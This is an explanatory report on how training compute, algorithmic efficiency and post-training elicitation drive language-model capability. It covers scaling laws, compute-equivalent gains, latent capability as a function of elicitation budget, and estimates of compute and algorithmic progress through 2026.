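# How compute, algorithms and elicitation drive AI capability, and how much capability is latent

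## What drives AI capability and what latent capability means

The capability of an AI system is how well it performs tasks such as answering exam questions, writing software or proving theorems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, have become more capable because developers have put more computation into training, found methods and data that get more out of each unit of computation, and found ways to draw better work from a model after its main training. If a new way of prompting a finished model improves its answers, the model was already capable of more than people had seen. Researchers call this unseen capability "latent", and its size matters when judging a model's dangers from test scores.

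### How developers build and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers have the network predict each next token in enormous amounts of text, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

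Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs. The reward may be based on human preferences or on a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this stage as requiring a moderate amount of computation and a lot of labour. Developers may then build a scaffold around the model, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in a loop.

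Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computation. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer. For most of the past decade, capability gains came largely from bigger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the same report, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference.

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and learning from it takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C ≈ 6ND operations. In 2022, Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9×10²³ FLOP. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes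 only about 1.4×10¹⁴ FLOP, so the model would have to generate some four billion such answers to use as much compute as its training did.

### The scaling law

The natural score for pre-training is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time.

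Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Both shrink ever more slowly as N and D grow. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

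The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the paper's figures and fitted the formula again. The published values implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla itself used 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the main cause was an optimisation program that had stopped too early. Rounding made the fit worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which imply a best ratio of about 20.

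With these constants one can compare Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model on which the company had spent about the same training compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Ideal predictor's loss (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Penalty for finite text | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
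| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it had seen. Chinchilla gives up a little on size and gains more on data.

The same formula gives the best split of any compute budget between parameters and tokens. Substituting C/(6N) for D makes the loss at a given C depend on N alone, and minimizing it shows that the best N grows as C raised to the power β/(α+β), which is 0.51 with the corrected constants. Parameters and tokens should therefore both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text for the same increase. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens.

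*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule minimises loss only for a fixed *training* budget. Developers who expect heavy use train smaller models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. The formula is also better at choosing a mix than at forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

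### Why a lower loss is not the same as usefulness

Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, which is more than seven points higher than Gopher. A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in scores because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. For example, one wrong digit in a long calculation barely changes the average but makes the answer wrong.

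Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss in only 18 of them. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, scattered, stayed flat, rose and then fell, or got worse. For the same task, which of two collections of web text appeared to train better models could also depend on whether loss was measured on ordinary web pages or on computer code.

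That is a serious problem when comparing models from different developers, but less so within a single model family. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability as long as the pre-training data stays the same, even when model size and design change. But training data has improved over the years, so a measure of progress that includes data has to use task performance as well as loss. Its results then depend partly on the peculiarities of the tasks chosen.

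### Effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained over a stated reference method. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a third of the training compute, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3×10²⁴ FLOP relative to the old one. The research group Epoch AI explains this with a graph of capability against compute, on which a better method shifts the whole curve to the left. Researchers call this shift over time algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data.

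A single multiplier works only if the new method leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. If the method helps large runs more than small ones, the efficiency gain changes with scale, and a figure for effective compute means little without the scale at which it holds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely. It multiplies improvements in chips, growth in spending and gains in algorithms into one growth rate for the whole stock of AI hardware, treating better algorithms as if they were additional machines.

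The same trick can put a value on techniques that people apply to a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
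3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

C and C′ refer to models that make the best use of their training budget. Suppose a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50% on a benchmark, and a technique raises its score to 60%. If a model without the technique would need 5×10²⁴ FLOP to score 60%, the CEG is 5. By the 20-to-1 rule, that larger model would have about 204 billion parameters rather than 91 billion, and would need 2.2 times as much text.

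A CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not mean a technique is equivalent to five times the compute in general, because extra pre-training tends to improve performance across tasks, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. The figure also depends on how steeply benchmark scores rise with compute. Where scores have nearly levelled off, a ten-point gain might be equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. Some gains have no compute equivalent. For example, a web browser lets a model look up this morning's news, which no amount of pre-training could provide.

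The third step is difficult in practice because an unaided model of exactly the right strength rarely exists. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could often estimate only a lower bound. For example, if a small model with the technique beats an unaided model trained with twenty times the compute, the CEG is at least 20. Most of the techniques they surveyed had an estimated CEG above 5.

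### Compute, algorithms and "unhobbling"

The best-known statement of the three-way split is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, divides the progress of the preceding four years into compute, algorithmic efficiencies and "unhobbling" gains. Compute means bigger computers. Algorithmic efficiencies are improvements that yield better base models and act as multipliers on compute, such as the Chinchilla rule, which Aschenbrenner estimates was worth a factor of three or more. He argues that models learn a great deal in pre-training but are "hobbled in all sorts of dumb ways", so fairly simple changes can "unlock significant latent capabilities". He counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, chain-of-thought prompting, scaffolds, tools and longer context (the amount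 of text a model can take in at once) as unhobbling.

Aschenbrenner expresses gains from compute and algorithms in a single unit, effective compute, but concedes that for gains from unhobbling it is "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale". The essay's main graph leaves out unhobbling.

The metaphor of removing a hobble also assumes that the model already had the ability. That seems fair for asking a model to work step by step, but less so for giving it a web browser, which supplies information the model never had. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, and researchers still dispute how far it adds new skills and how far it brings out existing ones. The categories also interact. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques applied after training start to work only once the model is large enough, so part of the apparent gain from these techniques depends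 on the compute used to train the model.

### Latent capability depends on a budget

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a given model can reach on a task. Latent capability is performance that a model could reach with a stated amount of elicitation but does not show in ordinary use or testing. If P(b) is the best score anyone could get from the model with an elicitation budget b, and P(0) is its ordinary score, the latent capability at that budget is P(b) − P(0). The budget covers skilled labour, training examples, compute for fine-tuning, compute per answer and access to tools.

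Latent capability has to be defined relative to a budget for further training. With enough training, almost any network could learn almost any skill, including a network with random parameters, and it would be odd to say the random network had the skill in latent form. Even a budget that sounds small can be enough to teach a model new skills. One per cent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run is 10²² FLOP, more than double the 4×10²¹ FLOP used to train GPT-2 in 2019, according to the Epoch AI estimate in *Situational Awareness*.

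METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, advises testers to measure the capabilities "accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". To do this, they look at why a model failed. Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably change. METR recommends fixing these or counting the run as a success. Other failures look real, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to fix these on practice tasks and accept any that remain in the final test. A third group of failures is easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix makes the model worse at another. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not checked by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

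What counts as plausible depends on who the tester is worried about. Someone who steals the model's parameters can fine-tune it, which a member of the public using a chat window cannot do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers as requiring elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model.

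The elicitation gap, the measured difference between standard and stronger elicitation, depends as much on the starting model as on the budget. In a companion experiment, METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 multi-step tasks that required tools. The base model in a simple scaffold succeeded on 5%. The version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 reached 30% in the same scaffold, and METR's best tools and selection methods raised that to 38%, though this further increase was not statistically significant. The gap was therefore 33 points from the base model and 8 from the post-trained one. The 33-point gap may be somewhat inflated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model.

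### Techniques not applied, not invented or not used

People speak of hidden capability in three situations that call for different evidence. In the simplest, a technique exists but the tester has not applied it. The remedy is to apply it and measure again. If an attempt with little effort fails, one with more effort might still succeed, so the strength of a negative result depends on how much effort went into the test.

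Nobody can run that test for a technique that does not exist yet. A tester in 2020 could not have included chain-of-thought prompting, which came into wide use around 2022. A finished model's latent capability at a given budget can grow from year to year as methods for using it improve, even though the model itself does not change. Any estimate therefore needs a date. The only evidence of how much future techniques might add is how much past ones added to the models of their time. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protective measures at capability levels somewhat below those they consider hazardous.

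Some capability is already on public sale, but few people use it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary customers use them. The company found that, among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much model reasoning as the median user. Among monthly users of its paid Enterprise product, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning. These figures measure usage, which is a loose proxy for what users got out of the tools, and OpenAI has an interest in heavier use. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product lacks a clear market. On either reading, the shortfall is in adoption, and a benchmark run with reasoning and data analysis switched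 on already measures the capability those customers leave unused.

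## Growth in training compute

Training compute is easier to measure than improvements in methods or data because it has a natural unit. But leading developers seldom disclose how much they use, so most figures for recent models are estimates by outsiders.

### How researchers estimate training compute

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D), the formula C ≈ 6ND gives its training compute. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, N is the number of parameters used per token, which may be a small fraction of the total.

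When the size is secret, researchers can start from the hardware instead:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, from the hardware used to train it, because there was better evidence about the computers than about the model. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate suggested that between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the run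 would have used 1.2×10²⁶ to 5.7×10²⁶ FLOP. The ends of these ranges combine several unlikely values, so the true figures are probably nearer the middle.

Some developers disclose too little for either method. To find models that had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searched benchmark leaderboards for any that scored as well as models known to exceed that threshold. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but a high score can also come from better methods rather than more compute, so compute figures inferred from scores would be useless for measuring efficiency.

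According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI's database lists 1,102 notable models but has no training compute figure for about half of them, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven largest known training runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic is absent from that list, although its models are among the strongest.

### How fast it has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year, which compounds over six years to an increase of between 4,100-fold and 47,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives about 5× a year for the largest training runs. Our World in Data gives 4.3× a year for all notable AI models since 2010.

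xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5×10²⁶. The highest estimate is now 9.4×10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

The compute used in the largest known training run rose by a factor of 1.9 in fourteen months. Growth of 5× a year would have raised it by a factor of about 6.5. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because records come in jumps and an undisclosed run may be larger. Still, the 5× trend describes a period that began in 2020, so it doesn't establish that the largest run grew fivefold in the past year.

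### Hardware and spending

Training compute can grow because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more computation. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training has risen 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. The product of these rates is 5.2× a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and hardware for one quarter.

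The split is approximate because the two rates come from different data, and the hardware rate has been very uneven. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Estimates of spending growth have also changed, and an older figure in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* was only 2.4× a year.

Physically, the growth comes from more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, because developers who start later can use better chips and methods. A developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to wait and do a shorter one. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth of 5× a year in training compute would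 fall to about 3.6× if nothing else changed.

### From physical to effective compute

Genewein and colleagues multiply hardware and spending by a third factor, algorithmic efficiency, to get growth in effective compute:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25 \approx 10 \text{ times a year}$$

The paper estimates that compute per dollar has improved 1.5× a year over six decades and that investment in computing hardware has grown 2.5× a year over the past decade. Multiplied together, these give 3.75× a year, which fits the paper's figure of about 4× a year for the largest training runs. The paper puts algorithmic progress at 3× a year and also cites an estimate of 6×.

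Genewein and colleagues describe the rounding from 11.25 to 10 as conservative. Over five years, the unrounded rate gives a 180,000-fold increase and the rounded one 100,000-fold, so the rounding matters more than it seems to. The choice of inputs has a larger effect. With Epoch AI's figure of 5× for physical compute, the same algorithmic factor gives 15× a year, and the higher algorithmic estimate gives 30×.

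The calculation also assumes that the world's stock of chips and the largest training run grow at the same rate, which is not true in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5× a year since 2024. This figure measures computation, so it already includes better hardware, whereas the 2.5 in the formula measures dollars. Multiplying the growth in computing power by 3 for algorithms gives 7.5× a year for newly sold chips, below the supposedly conservative 10×.

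| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 3,125× | Epoch AI |
| Compute for all notable models, since 2010 | 4.3× | 1,470× | Our World in Data |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× | 525× | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 98× | Epoch AI |
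| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 7× | Epoch AI |

If the compute used for a training run grows 5× a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5×, the run's share of that supply doubles each year. According to Epoch AI, the top laboratories have likewise increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, and once that share is large, their growth will depend on how fast the industry can produce chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes.

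A shortage of money could also slow the growth of training compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a frontier training run costs about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that capital spending at five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In a case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch AI judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

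### Where the compute goes

For years, total training compute described a language model well because nearly all of it went into pre-training. Most models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to use large amounts of reinforcement learning effectively in reasoning models. Two models with the same total can now divide it very differently between pre-training and post-training.

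Reinforcement learning compute is also harder to count. The model generates many attempts at a problem before it learns from them, and generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Reinforcement learning can therefore take up a large share of the chip-hours but a much smaller share of the FLOP. It is also unclear what to include in a run's total. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a model trained on text generated by a larger model should include the compute used to train the larger one.

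Final training runs are a minor part of a laboratory's spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving its models to users. The highest cost given above for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of the research figure. Epoch AI concludes that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. The financial data came from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI's estimate for experiments is what remains after subtracting the final runs of released models, so it may include models that OpenAI trained but never released.

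Company budgets have since grown greatly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was $433 million for the whole of 2023, but almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. A developer can use the extra compute for a larger training run, for more experiments or to serve more users. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center at the time could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month. A laboratory looking for better methods may learn more from twenty medium-sized experiments than from one large run.

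### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

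Epoch AI's explanation begins with the 100-to-1 ratio of pre-training to post-training spending. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling the pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling the post-training costs only another $4 million. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training improved the model at least as much as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that these techniques could match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training, so a $22 million model could equal a $202 million one trained without them. The estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

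Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning at that scale needed more experiments and more good training problems than OpenAI had time to produce. Experiments take longer on large models, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. This explanation is an inference from the outside, since OpenAI has not published the training compute of either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

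Total training compute alone would have been a poor guide to AI progress in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Most of the best models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and GPT-5 was an extreme case. The compute used in the largest training runs kept growing at about 5× a year, but those runs did not always produce the best models. Meanwhile, capability began to improve faster. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

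The saving could only happen once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

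That prediction was right. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said the model came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. This is consistent with the estimate of 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI used Blackwell chips, which peak at about 2.5×10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would need about 109 days. The estimate is 1.6 to 7.6 times the compute calculated above for GPT-4.5, depending on which end of that range is used, and close to what GPT-5 would have needed on the old trend. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next.

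The extra compute did not put OpenAI far ahead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At the index's growth rate of 14 points a year, that lead equals less than two months of progress. Without a compute figure for Fable 5.1, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its score came from better methods or from a training run similar in size to Astra's.

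### What the laboratories credit

Developers know how they divided their compute, but their public explanations are vague. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not say how much each contributed.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend on an internal capability index, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

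Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named another cause, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next ones. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the comments to the Financial Times.

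The two statements are compatible if AI assistance became more useful in the autumn, or if it had been keeping progress steady while research got harder. The October statement is stronger evidence about speed, because the company had an index and a count of code changes to support it, whereas Kavukcuoglu's was a general remark in an interview.

More compute and AI-assisted research also overlap as explanations, because running coding agents for research takes compute that a laboratory could otherwise use for training or for customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

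## Estimating algorithmic progress from past models

A laboratory can measure how much its methods have improved by retraining an old design and comparing it with a new one. Outsiders mostly have to work from existing models. For each model, they need an estimate of its training compute, a measure of its capability and a release date. They work out how much improvement the extra compute explains and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra inputs cannot explain. The remainder also includes anything the researchers fail to count, such as cleaner data or undisclosed training.

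Some researchers fit one formula relating performance, compute and time to all the models at once. Others pick a level of capability and track the smallest amount of compute that has reached it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3× to 60× a year. The difference matters for any law that applies only above a certain amount of training compute. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, a developer two years from now could match it with 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP at 3× a year, or with 400 times less (2.8×10²¹ FLOP) at 60× a year.

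### Adding time to the scaling law

The 3× comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Putting these into the scaling law gives

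$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\, e^{-\alpha g_N t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\, e^{-\beta g_D t}$$

If two models have the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, the later one should therefore have the lower loss. The fit gives α, β and the products αg_N and βg_D, so the researchers divide the products by α and β to get the growth rates g_N and g_D.

Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. Anything that grows at a rate g doubles every ln 2/g years, so the doubling times combine as

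$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

If the parameters needed for a given loss halved every 20 months and the text needed halved every 15, the compute needed would halve every 8.6 months.

Ho's team gathered data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. They had all the data the formula needs for 231 of the models, which date from 2012 to 2023. The losses were measured on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection of text researchers have used for decades. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

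In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, which matches this interval. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with updated data also widened the interval, to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

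Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, roughly what ten years of halving every 8.4 months would produce. The total is very sensitive to the halving time. The ends of the original interval for the halving time give about 340× and 100 million× over the same ten years. Ho's team warn that they saw no gain of even 10,000× between actual models in their data. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with close to modern amounts of compute, so there is no model from that time to compare with modern ones.

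The team also estimated the gain from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Their model allowed transformers to have a different loss from older designs with the same effective parameters and data. They found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Their data were too sparse to do the same for smaller inventions.

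### A rate is not a share

Ho's team also concluded that 60% to 95% of the performance gains came from scaling up models and data, and only 5% to 40% from better algorithms. These shares are consistent with a 22,000× gain in efficiency because they measure how much of the improvement between two particular models came from scaling up, whereas the rate of efficiency gain measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

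The team calculated the shares using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. They took the older model in a pair and changed four things to match the newer one: the number of parameters, the amount of text, and how efficiently the model used each. The effect of each change depends on which others came before it, so they averaged over every possible order. Algorithms accounted for 41% of the predicted improvement between a simple recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, of 2016. Algorithms accounted for only 7% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. Developers had by then begun spending far more on compute, which shrinks the share due to algorithms even if methods improve as fast as before.

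A low share for algorithms in the growth of effective compute is not evidence that they improve slowly, because the share also depends on how fast training compute grows. If algorithms improve 2.7× a year and training compute grows 5× a year, algorithms contribute 38% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute grew only 1.5× a year, their share would rise to 71% with the same rate of algorithmic improvement.

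### Differences between laboratories

A more serious weakness is that the formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, as if every laboratory in a given year had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can make the estimate of progress too high or too low.

If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most text, the formula attributes to text some of the reduction in loss that came from better methods. It then overestimates the benefit of text and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If the best laboratories instead use less text because they are already ahead, the errors are reversed. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's skill and its use of text was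 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill found a hint that Ho's estimate is too high, although the more natural guess is that strong laboratories have more of everything, which would make it too low. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho's fit. Since the rate of progress is βg_D divided by β, a value of β that is nine times too small could make the exponential rate, though not the yearly multiplier, nine times too high. If this held for parameters as well as text, 2.7× a year would become about 1.1×, and the compute needed would take more than six years to halve.

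That correction is probably too large. Ho's preferred fit leaves out E, the irreducible part of the loss. Without that floor, the curve needs a small exponent to flatten out as real losses do, so β should be lower even without selection bias. The product βg_D should shrink along with β, leaving their ratio much the same, and Ho's team found that including E did not change their doubling times. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

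One partial remedy is to allow for differences in efficiency between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Progress shared by the whole field was 7.5× between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5× a year. This is close to Ho's estimate, though it comes from later models and a different measure.

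It does not fully answer Whitfill's objection. With developer and date accounted for, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If developers give their biggest training runs to their most promising designs, the bias remains even in comparisons between models from the same developer.

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but this share again depends heavily on which models are compared. The best early model in their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B and the best late one was GPT-4.5, and their training compute differed by nearly 5,000×. At the 5× a year typical of frontier models, compute would have grown only about 14-fold in the same time. On a logarithmic scale, a 7.5× gain in efficiency would make up 44% of the combined growth in compute and efficiency if compute grew 14-fold, compared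 with 19% if it grew 5,000-fold.

### The least compute that reaches a fixed level

Researchers can also estimate progress without a scaling law. They choose a score, find the first model to reach it, and then look for later models that each reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted to these models' training compute over time is the rate of progress.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the score used to measure it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) compares several accuracy thresholds on a standard image recognition test. The compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days. Few models have reached a high threshold, and the first to do so may have used much more compute than it needed.

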